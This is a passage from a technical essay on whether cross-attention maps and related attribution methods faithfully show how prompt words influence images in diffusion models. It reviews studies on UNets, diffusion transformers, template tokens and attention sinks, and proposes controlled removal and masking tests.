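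Correlation may also be the wrong summary. Kong and colleagues mainly claim that leaving out a word with low CMI should have little effect. When the CMI is high, they find that the change may or may not be where the CMI map is bright, and that it can spread over the whole picture. The claim about low CMI could therefore be true in every case even if the correlations were modest, because removing some high-CMI words would cause local changes and removing others would cause global ones. It would be more direct to count how many words with CMI below some cutoff changed the picture when removed, then do the same for words with weak attention maps.

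### Why leaving out "bed" changed nothing

One example is a photograph of a woman on a bed in a hospital. The attention map for "bed" highlights the bed, but leaving the word out has no visible effect. Kong and colleagues explain that the rest of the caption implies a bed, since a woman in a hospital is probably on one. The word's CMI is low, as this explanation predicts.

The starting noise could also be a reason, because it came from a photograph with a bed in it. But the low CMI suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. The CMI includes noise levels at which the photograph is almost invisible, and there the word "bed" should have helped the UNet if the rest of the caption hadn't already implied one. Generating pictures from the shortened caption with 20 ordinary seeds would test this. If most of them contain a bed, the rest of the caption is enough to produce one.

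In either case, the example shows that a map can locate an object correctly even though the picture would have been the same without the word. The map shows where the picture matches "bed", but it can't show whether removing the word would change the picture.

Several of their figures exaggerate the contrast between the attention maps and the CMI maps, though, because they scale the two differently. The CMI maps share a fixed colour scale with a maximum of 0.15 bits per pixel, so a word that adds little has a dark map. The attention maps follow Tang and colleagues in scaling each map separately, so even a word with little attention gets bright areas. The image-level correlations are better evidence than these figures.

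A word may have contributed to a picture even if removing it changes nothing. If the word and its context are each enough to produce an object, removing either one leaves the object in place. *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't* gives an example with the prompt "a man without glasses", for which Stable Diffusion tends to draw a man with glasses. Setting the vector for "glasses" to zero didn't remove the glasses, and neither did zeroing the vectors for all the end tokens instead. Zeroing both did remove them, but it often changed other parts of the picture too.

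Glasses are also common in pictures generated from the prompt "a man". *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't* attributes this partly to training photographs of men in glasses whose captions don't mention the glasses. So the model can draw an object that the prompt doesn't mention, and a removal test has to count how often that happens.

CMI has the same limitation as removal, because it measures only what a word adds to the rest of the caption. In one caption, "turboprop" already describes the plane, so "airplane" adds almost nothing, and its CMI map fails to highlight the plane. Plain mutual information, which compares the word on its own with no caption, does highlight it. For nouns, the two measures usually agree, with a correlation of 0.89 across pictures. For verbs, adverbs, prepositions and other abstract words, the correlation is only 0.17, and the CMI is close to zero in most cases.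 By Kong and colleagues' reasoning, leaving out most of these words should hardly change the picture, even though each has an attention map.

Swapping a word can be more informative than removing it when the context is strong. If "bed" is removed, the rest of the caption still suggests a bed. Replacing "bed" with "table" makes the word conflict with the rest of the caption, and the image then shows which had more influence.

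### When one word changes the whole picture

Two examples from Kong and colleagues show how much the pixel-level results can vary. In one, the change stayed local and correlated at 0.77 with the attention map and 0.73 with CMI. In the other, changing one word altered the whole picture, and the correlations were −0.21 for attention and 0.25 for CMI. The negative value means that the picture tended to change less where the attention map was brighter.

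They attribute this to the many steps of generation. A small change in the first step gives the second step a different latent, and by the end the whole composition may be different. The first example shows that an attention map can predict where a local change will occur as well as CMI does. In the second example, the map may still be correct about where the word's vector entered the image, since the change could have spread from there.

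A fairer test of the map would compare the two runs before the change has spread. You could take the latent from one step of the original run, have the UNet predict the noise with and without the word, and compare the difference between the two predictions with the map from that step. CMI does something close to this at a single noise level. If the map matches this difference but not the change in the finished picture, later processing has probably spread the effect. If it matches neither, the map is a poor guide even to the word's immediate effect.

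L2 distance can also exaggerate a change. If a zebra's stripes shift sideways by the width of one stripe, black pixels become white and white ones black, though the picture still shows the same animal in the same place. A zebra detector would give nearly the same result for both pictures, and their CLIP similarity would be high. But these measures can miss a change in texture, so it makes sense to use one of them alongside L2.

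### What else changes when a word is deleted

Deleting a word changes more than one column of attention weights. In "a man riding a red bicycle", "red" is at position 5 and "bicycle" at position 6. Deleting "red" has several effects:

- **Context.** The vector for "bicycle" no longer includes anything about red, and neither do the end tokens.
- **Position.** "Bicycle" moves to position 5. CLIP adds information about position to each token, so this alone changes the vector for "bicycle" somewhat.
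- **Padding.** In Stable Diffusion 1, another end token fills the free position at the end of the sequence.
- **Competition.** The attention weight that "red" had goes to the other tokens.

The vectors for "a man riding a" stay the same because CLIP's text encoder is causal. Deleting a word near the start of a long prompt therefore changes many more vectors than deleting one near the end. If deleting an early word has a larger effect than deleting a late one, part of the difference may be due to their positions.

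Different edits leave different things unchanged:

| Edit | Later words' positions | Later words' vectors | End tokens' vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| delete the word | change | change | change |
| swap it for a word with as many tokens | stay the same | change | change |
| replace its vector after encoding | stay the same | stay the same | stay the same |

Deleting a word is the right way to test its total effect on the picture, but it is too broad a test of the word's map, which shows the attention to a single vector. Replacing only that vector corresponds more closely to what the map shows.

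### Scoring the shift in each head

Maliha and Hougen (*Findings of the ACL*, July 2026) record the UNet's cross-attention during a run and turn it into a map for each token. They then remove one word at a time and regenerate the image with the same seed. Their spike score uses a divergence to measure how much each head's distribution of token contributions changes between the runs with and without the word.

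They applied this method to prompts that combine several things and to difficult descriptions of relations. They report systematic patterns in how tokens connect to parts of the picture, and attention heads that specialize at different denoising steps. They present the removals as a way to establish causal faithfulness, meaning that the maps reflect what the tokens do.

The pictures made without the word are evidence of causal influence, because only the prompt differs between the runs. A shift in the heads is weaker evidence, and some of it is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a head gives "red" a weight of a, and deleting the word leaves the scores of all the other tokens unchanged. The softmax then divides each remaining weight by 1 − a. If the score were the KL divergence of the new weights from the old ones, it would be

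KL(new ‖ old) = −log(1 − a)

With an attention weight of 0.04 on "red", the score is 0.04, and with a weight of 0.20, it is 0.22. In this simple case, the score depends only on how much attention the word originally had. A strong map would go with a high score even if the word had no effect on the picture, so agreement between the two wouldn't be independent evidence for the map.

In a real run, the other tokens' scores change too, partly because the text encoder produces new vectors. After the first step, the latents also differ, so the queries differ in every head. A head's attention may then change because the picture has changed, even if that head didn't contribute to the change. Comparing the heads on the same latent, with the full prompt and with the shortened one, would remove the effect of the different latents.

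A head's attention can also shift a great deal yet add almost nothing to the image features, if the value vectors for the tokens involved are short. When Yi and colleagues swapped in new keys for the end tokens, the attention weights changed, but the pictures fitted the prompt about as well as before.

Spike scores could still be useful for choosing which heads to test. One could check, over many prompts and seeds, whether removing higher-scoring words changes the picture more. A stronger test would be to set the output of the ten highest-scoring heads to zero, then do the same with ten other heads from the same layers. If zeroing the first group had a much larger effect on the thing the word names, the score would have identified heads that matter for generating it.

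### Masking the word after encoding

The second test replaces the word's vector after the text encoder has processed the whole prompt. The clean padding vectors used by Kaplan and colleagues and in *Padding Tone* are a better replacement than zeros because they keep the usual distribution of values in the encoder's output.

Masking one vector often has little effect. When Yu and colleagues masked every word vector in a short prompt, the picture could still show the dog or car named in the prompt. The object disappeared when they masked the words together with the first few padding vectors, up to position 11. Masking positions 40 to 76 didn't remove it, so the copies in the padding vectors near the words seem to matter most. For a short prompt in Stable Diffusion 1, it therefore helps to mask the word alone, then the end tokens alone, then both, as in the test with glasses.

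When a word has several tokens, the test should mask them all together as well as each one separately. If masking one piece of "pelican" has no effect, that piece may have been redundant. In FLUX, Kaplan and colleagues identified the tokens that couldn't produce their word or phrase on their own, and removed all of them from 339 prompts. When the original picture had matched its prompt, the new one still did in at least 98% of cases. The overall share of matching pictures rose from 83.5% to 87.0%.

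Deletion and masking are most informative together:

| Deleting the word | Masking its vector | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| large change | large change | the word's own vector matters |
| large change | little change | the word acts mainly through later vectors, such as the end tokens |
| little change | little change | the context or the starting noise supplies the object, or the word has no effect |
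| little change | large change | the replacement vector may be disturbing the picture |

The second row is the hardest case to interpret from a map. The word affected the picture, but not through attention to its own vector, so a bright patch in the right place would give the wrong idea of how the word had its effect.

Neither test shows when during a run the word matters. *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (2025) studies this by adding a concept to the prompt partway through a run and measuring how the probability that it appears in the final picture depends on the step at which it was added. The steps that gave the highest probability differed between models and between concepts, even concepts of the same type.

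This method needs no access to the model's internals, and researchers could compare its results with separate maps for each step. Suppose the map for "hat" is sharpest at step 40 of 50, but adding "hat" to the prompt after step 15 never produces a hat. The late map would then probably reflect a hat that earlier steps had already drawn. The word might still affect the hat's details at step 40, but a test that checks only whether a hat appears would miss this.

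### Testing one map

A test of the map for "hat" in "a man in a hat on a beach" could go like this:

1. Choose the prompt, the word, the layers and heads, and 20 seeds before looking at any maps.
2. For each seed, generate the picture from the full prompt and save the map with its original values.
3. Generate it again without "hat", keeping the sampler, the number of steps and the guidance scale the same.
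4. Generate it with a change to a control word that should hardly matter, such as "the" instead of "a" before "hat".
5. Generate it from the full prompt with the vector for "hat" replaced by a padding vector. As a control, replace the vector for the "a" before "hat" in another run.
6. For each edit, record whether the hat is still there, how large the change is, and how well its location matches the map.

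Using several seeds separates the word's effect from the peculiarities of one starting point. If a hat appears in 19 of 20 pictures with the word and 2 of 20 without it, the word clearly matters. If the counts are 19 and 17, most of the hats don't depend on the word, and a single seed could easily have given the wrong impression.

Changing a control word shows how much the picture changes after almost any edit. If removing "hat" gives an average L2 distance of 40 and changing "a" to "the" gives 35, most of the 40 probably comes from changing the prompt at all, rather than from removing "hat" in particular. The control word should be close to the tested word in the prompt, so that both edits affect about the same number of later vectors. Deleting a word also shifts the positions of the words after it, which a swap doesn't, so deleting a nearby word with little content would be a useful extra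 control.

The map also needs a control, because the masks of even unrelated words overlap a lot. The change after removing "hat" may also fit the map for "man" or "beach". If its correlation is 0.50 with the map for "hat" and 0.48 with the map for "man", the result is only weak evidence of a link specific to "hat". A much higher correlation with the map for "hat" than with the other maps would be good evidence that the map predicts where the word has an effect.

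The image-level correlation depends on differences in strength between maps, so the test has to cover many words or prompts and use unscaled maps. It is best to calculate the pixel-level correlation separately for each picture and report the average and the spread, because an average of 0.2 could come from weak agreement in every picture or from a mixture of values like 0.77 and −0.21.

Neighbouring positions tend to change together, so the 4,096 cells of a 64 × 64 grid aren't independent observations. Pictures from the same prompt aren't fully independent either. An error estimate for a claim about prompts in general should therefore treat each prompt as one observation, however many seeds and cells it includes.

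## Other attribution methods and diffusion models without a UNet

An attention map leaves out the value vectors and shows only where a word's contribution enters the image, not what happens to it later. Some methods try to trace that contribution to the finished picture, using either gradients or a network designed for the purpose. The choice of network also matters, because many newer models have replaced the UNet with a diffusion transformer, which often handles text differently.

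### A network whose output divides among the words

For a given input x, an ordinary neural network behaves roughly like f(x) = W(x)x + b(x). The matrix W(x) shows how much each part of the input contributes, but the bias b(x) doesn't belong to any part. B-cos networks leave out the biases, so their output is exactly W(x)x. Each unit in such a network computes

output = |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) · ŵᵀx

where w is the unit's weight vector, ŵ is the same vector scaled to length 1, and B is a setting greater than 1. With B = 2, an input at 60 degrees to the weights has a cosine of 0.5, so the first factor halves the output. This pushes the weights to line up with the inputs that matter, which makes W(x) easier to interpret.

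Bernold, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks*, rebuilt the UNet of Stable Diffusion 2.1 in this way. The output is the sum of the terms Wᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is the vector of the prompt's i-th token, and each term is that token's contribution to every number in the picture.

They gave the UNet each token's initial vector, before CLIP's text encoder mixes the words, and masked the start token, end token and padding. The vector for "penguin" therefore contains nothing about "green", and the end token cannot pass on information about the rest of the prompt. They also dropped the autoencoder and worked directly on 64 × 64 pixel images. Each pixel has six values (red, green, blue and 1 minus each), so that dark colours produce as strong a signal as bright ones.

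The UNet still needs a noisy picture as well as the text, and the picture acts like a bias. To see how much this matters, Bernold and colleagues rebuilt a picture of "a penguin with green hat" from the tokens' contributions alone. The result was too dark, so they corrected it. Each colour value and its opposite should add up to 1, so they divided both by their sum, which would turn 0.30 and 0.10 into 0.75 and 0.25. After this correction, the mean squared error was 0.0045, which means a typical error of about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

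Together, the contributions therefore account for most of that picture. But removing a word wouldn't necessarily subtract only its contribution, because W depends on all the tokens and on the noisy picture.

A complete set of maps would also take a lot of computation, because the output has 64 × 64 × 6 = 24,576 values and the usual way to compute W takes a backward pass for each. Bernold and colleagues avoid this by adding up each token's contributions over all pixels and colours, which takes a single backward pass. They then take the absolute value of each total and report it as a percentage of the sum for all tokens. Their main tests use these percentages, so the tests don't show how well the method locates a word's effect.

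Adding everything up can also hide an effect. A word that makes a pixel redder may add 0.2 to the red value and subtract 0.2 from its opposite, so the two changes cancel out. Still, "green" scored higher than "a" in the penguin example, and the dataset averages look sensible, with 27.8% for "flamingo" and 15.6% for "cat" but 3.0% for "a" and 1.9% for "or".

In another example, the model failed to draw a shark, and the word "shark" scored only 0.18%. Attention maps don't reveal such failures, since the map for a missing object can look bright. But Bernold and colleagues trained the model on 100,000 images chosen for five things (bananas, cats, goats, flamingos and penguins), so "shark" may have had little effect on any picture. They call the method reliable at detecting such failures, but showing this would require a count over many prompts. The model also draws worse pictures than an ordinary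 one, and its scores can't explain a picture from a standard version of Stable Diffusion.

### Gradients and fair shares

Gradients work with existing models. They measure how much a small change to a token's vector would change a number computed from the picture, such as a detector's confidence that it shows a bed. If the detector is already certain, though, the gradient may be close to zero even for a word that was essential.

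Integrated gradients deal with this by starting from a neutral vector E′, such as zeros, and moving towards the real vector E in small steps:

φᵢ = (Eᵢ − E′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂Eᵢ dα

The gradient is evaluated at E′ + α(E − E′), and φᵢ is the score for token i. The scores of all the tokens add up to the change in F from the neutral prompt to the real one.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide credit among words by averaging each word's effect over every order in which the words could be added. In the hospital photograph, leaving out "bed" changed nothing, and conditional mutual information gave the word little credit. But if "bed" and the rest of the caption are each enough to produce a bed, the word gets a credit of 1 when it is added first and 0 when it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0.5. This is a better measure of what the word contributed, but not of what would happen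 without it.

An exact Shapley calculation for the six tokens of "a man riding a red bicycle" requires 64 pictures, one for each subset of the tokens. The Aumann–Shapley value replaces the subsets by scaling all the prompt's vectors together from zero to full strength, which gives the same formula as integrated gradients with a starting point of zero.

One backward pass computes the gradient of a single number, F, with respect to all the tokens. This is practical if F describes the whole picture, but a map needs a separate F for each part of the picture. A 512 × 512 colour picture has 786,432 values, so with 25 points on the path from E′ to E, computing a gradient for every value would take almost 20 million backward passes, each through every denoising step. Forward-mode differentiation, which calculates how all the pixels respond to one token at a time, would reduce this to one run for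 each token at each point.

DiffuSAGE, which comes from a master's thesis by Yadeta (2025), *Attribution Methods for Explainability of Predictive and Deep Generative Diffusion Models*, avoids the cost by using one F for the whole picture: the CLIP similarity between picture and prompt. It uses 25 points on the path and 100 denoising steps of Stable Diffusion 1.5. For the location of a word's effect, it goes back to attention:

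Rᵢ = Σₜ wₜ (Aᵢₜ ⊙ |∇F|ₜ)

Here Aᵢₜ is the attention map of token i at step t, wₜ is the weight of that step, and ⊙ multiplies the two maps cell by cell. In Yadeta's pseudocode, ∇F is the gradient with respect to the latent, which is the same for every token, so only the attention maps distinguish "horse" from "astronaut". If the map for "chair" has the shape of another object, this method could easily highlight that object too.

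The evaluation is also weak. Yadeta added tokens in order of importance and measured how quickly the model's score recovered, then removed them in the same order and measured how quickly it fell. DiffuSAGE scored 0.82 for adding tokens (higher is better) and 0.55 for removing them (lower is better). The best results from the other methods were 0.73 and 0.60. The comparison gives no margins of error and tests only the ranking of the words. Yadeta checked the region maps by eye and with a survey, which can show that they look plausible but not that they are faithful.

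### Text and image in one attention layer

A diffusion transformer splits the latent into small patches and processes them in a stack of similar blocks, without shrinking the grid. Its attention maps are therefore all the same size, so there are no coarse and fine maps to combine.

Some of these models, such as PixArt, keep separate cross-attention layers, so recording a map works much as it does in a UNet. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use joint attention instead. They put the text tokens and image positions into one sequence, and every member of the sequence has a query, a key and a value. The attention matrix then has four blocks:

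| | Text keys | Image keys |
|---|---|---|
| Text queries | text-to-text | text-to-image |
| Image queries | image-to-text | image-to-image |

The image-to-text block, in which the queries come from the image and the values from the text, corresponds to cross-attention in a UNet. A word's map is its column in this block. The block's rows sum to less than 1 because each image position also attends to other image positions. Rescaling the rows to sum to 1 would hide how much attention the text receives in total.

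Joint attention also changes the text vectors. Each layer updates the vector for "dog" with information from the other words and from the picture, whereas in a UNet that vector stays the same throughout the run. The word's key and value can therefore differ from one denoising step to the next, and a late map may be bright partly because the vector for "dog" has taken in features from the dog in the picture.

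In FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, the prompt also affects the image by a route other than attention. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) describes how both models use a single CLIP vector for the whole prompt to adjust the features in every layer. An attention map can't show what this vector does. The best argument for cross-attention maps in Stable Diffusion 1 is that the prompt affects the image only through cross-attention, and this argument doesn't apply to these models.

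### Comparing outputs instead of weights

Helbling and colleagues' method makes maps for any list of single-token concepts, such as "cat", "grass" and "sky", whether or not they are in the prompt. It works in four steps:

1. The text encoder turns each concept into a vector.
2. In every joint attention layer, the concepts get queries, keys and values from the matrices that the model uses for text. They attend to the image positions and to each other.
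3. The image positions and prompt tokens ignore the concepts, so the picture stays the same.
4. The program compares the layer's output vector for each image position with its output vector for each concept, and applies a softmax over the concepts.

The comparison is between the attention operation's image outputs, oₓ, and its concept outputs, o_c, after the operation has combined the values. The map is softmax(oₓo_cᵀ).

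They tested the method by adding noise to photographs and running them through a fast version of FLUX. They averaged the maps from the last ten of 18 layers. The table shows the mean IoU on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Method | Model | ImageNet-Segmentation | Pascal VOC, one class | Pascal VOC, several classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion 2 | 47.6 | 45.0 | not tested |
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion XL | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
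| attention weights | FLUX | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
| self-attention | DINO | 69.4 | 64.3 | not tested |
| ConceptAttention | FLUX | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |

The comparison with DAAM changes both the model and the method, so the two FLUX rows are a better test of the method. In those rows, maps made from the outputs scored higher than maps made from the weights on all three sets. But on ImageNet-Segmentation, ConceptAttention is less than two points ahead of DINO, an image model that receives no words. Most of those photographs show one central object, so a method can score well by finding whatever stands out. The photographs with several classes are a harder test of whether a map matches its word, and ConceptAttention's lead over the weights is largest there.

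The outputs may be better because each one already averages values from many image positions. Patches of the same cat attend to each other and so get similar outputs, much as self-attention in FA-Seg spreads a bright patch over a whole object. Value vectors alone scored only 29.7 on ImageNet-Segmentation.

None of this tests causal influence. Step 3 prevents the concepts from affecting the picture, so even a perfect map for "cat" shows only that the model's features can locate a cat.

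### Finding the route for "above"

In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) went further towards a causal account, in a much simpler setting. They trained small PixArt-style models to draw two coloured shapes from prompts such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". Text enters these models only through cross-attention.

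To search more than 10 million attention maps, they grouped the text tokens by role (relation word, first shape, second shape) and the image positions by object. They then averaged the attention between each pair of groups over the denoising steps, which gave one number per head for each pair. A head that consistently links the first object to the relation word then stands out.

In one version of the model, every word had a fixed random vector, so the vectors contained nothing about neighbouring words. The search found two important heads in its largest model:

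- **A relation head in layer 2.** Its map for "above" is a smooth gradient that is brightest at the top of the picture. It appears at the very first step, when the picture is still pure noise. The head marks the positions where the first object should go.
- **An object head in layer 4.** It becomes active a few steps later and links the marked positions to the word for the shape, such as "square".

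Blocking the relation head's attention to the relation words reduced the share of correct layouts from 67% to 33%. Blocking the object head's attention to the shape words reduced the share of correct shapes from 90% to 76%. Blocking other heads had little effect. Wang and colleagues also added the relation head's output to plain position vectors and fed the sums to the object head, which was enough to direct its attention to "square" at the marked positions.

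This is some of the best evidence that an attention map can show a word influencing the image. The relation head's map appears before the object does, so it can't reflect an object that is already there. It also wouldn't score well on an outline test at that stage, because it covers a region rather than a shape.

Wang and colleagues no longer found a clear relation head when they used T5, a pretrained text encoder that mixes information from the whole sentence into each vector. Masking the relation words hardly affected the pictures, but masking the word for the second shape cut the accuracy for shapes, for matching each shape with its colour, and for layout by 50%. The layout information had moved into that word's vector. When they subtracted the part of the vector that stood for "lower left" and added three times the part for "lower right", the objects moved accordingly.

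This route was fragile. Adding "the" before the second object reduced the share of correct layouts from 81% to 50% in the model with T5, while the model with random vectors stayed at about 85%. A model with a CLIP text encoder behaved much like the one with T5.

The models had only three shapes and two colours to learn, so a large model may work differently. In PixArt-Sigma, a full-size pretrained model, only 8 of 30 object pairs gave usable results. In that model, both the relation words and the object words carried information about the layout, and a few heads were strongly associated with the layout.

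### Attention to the chat template

Some recent models use a language model as their text encoder and wrap the prompt in a chat template, fixed text that marks each speaker's turn. In Qwen-Image, five template tokens follow the prompt: a marker that closes the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the word "assistant" and another line break.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, measured where the attention from image positions went for 553 short prompts. The template tokens received 19% of it and the prompt's own words less than 5%. The rest went to other image positions. With long prompts, the words together received more attention than the template, but each template token still received about seven times as much as each word. Template tokens also received most of the attention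 to text in FLUX.2 and Krea-2-Turbo.

This looks like the end tokens in Stable Diffusion 1, but the template tokens contain very little of the prompt when they leave the text encoder. Swapping in another prompt's template tokens left the object unchanged, whereas swapping end tokens in Stable Diffusion can turn a bird into a chair. Even template tokens averaged over 100 other prompts usually gave nearly the same picture, with a median similarity of 0.99.

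Li and colleagues argue that the template tokens pick up the object's identity inside the transformer. They ran a fast version of the model for one step with the prompt "An apple" and blocked some of the template tokens' attention. The apple still appeared when the template tokens couldn't attend to the words, but disappeared when they couldn't attend to the image positions in the first two blocks. They propose that information about the apple moves from the words to the image positions in the first block and from there to the template tokens in the second, and that later layers get it from the template tokens.

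They then copied queries, keys and values from a run for "A banana" into the apple run, one head at a time. This produced a banana after about 18% of the 1,440 heads when they started with the heads that gave the words the least attention, but not when they started with those that gave the words the most.

But each copied head also brought in the banana run's image features, so the banana may have come from those. In a further test that supports this, Li and colleagues copied only the template tokens' queries, keys and values. The apple soon broke down, but no banana appeared. The template tokens seem to be needed to keep the object intact, at least in this set-up, but the evidence that they store its identity is weaker. Li and colleagues accept that the words and especially the image positions carry part of that identity.

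In the last 80% of the steps, switching off the 288 heads that gave the most attention to the prompt's words reduced accuracy on GenEval, a test of whether pictures contain the right objects, only from 76.1 to 75.5. Switching off 288 random heads reduced it to 51.3. The heads with the brightest word maps were therefore among the least important in those steps, yet a plain sum over heads gives them the most influence on the map.

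### What carries over from UNets

Scattered early attention is a warning sign of a poor image in diffusion models with or without a UNet. Cui and colleagues show a FLUX run in which the map for the requested building blocks was diffuse at step 5, and the finished picture had no blocks. Their quality predictor worked on FLUX and Qwen-Image, which have no UNet, and on Stable Diffusion XL, which has one.

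A word's information can also move to other tokens. In Stable Diffusion 1 it collects in the end tokens, and in the small T5 models it collects in the second shape word.

Tokens that attract far more attention than their content justifies also appear in these models, but they are no longer reliably at the start of the prompt. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) looked for the most-attended token in each head and step of Stable Diffusion 3. It was almost always a text token, and almost never the first item in the joint sequence. This doesn't rule out the prompt's start token, because the favoured positions were around 4,016 to 4,231, which suggests that the 4,096 image positions come first and that item 0 is a corner of the picture.

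They then blocked attention to that token in one middle layer. Over 553 prompts, the average CLIP similarity between picture and prompt changed by only 0.0005, but the pictures looked different. On 64 prompts, blocking the most-attended token changed the pictures about six times as much as blocking a random one, on a measure of visual difference. Blocking the most-attended tokens in the middle block of Stable Diffusion XL, which has a UNet, also left the match with the prompt unchanged.

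These results don't contradict the template study. Wu and Summa blocked one token per head in a single layer, so the other tokens and layers could make up for it. Stable Diffusion 3 also has no chat template. Yu and colleagues did much more damage in a UNet by masking the start token's vector, which affects every layer.
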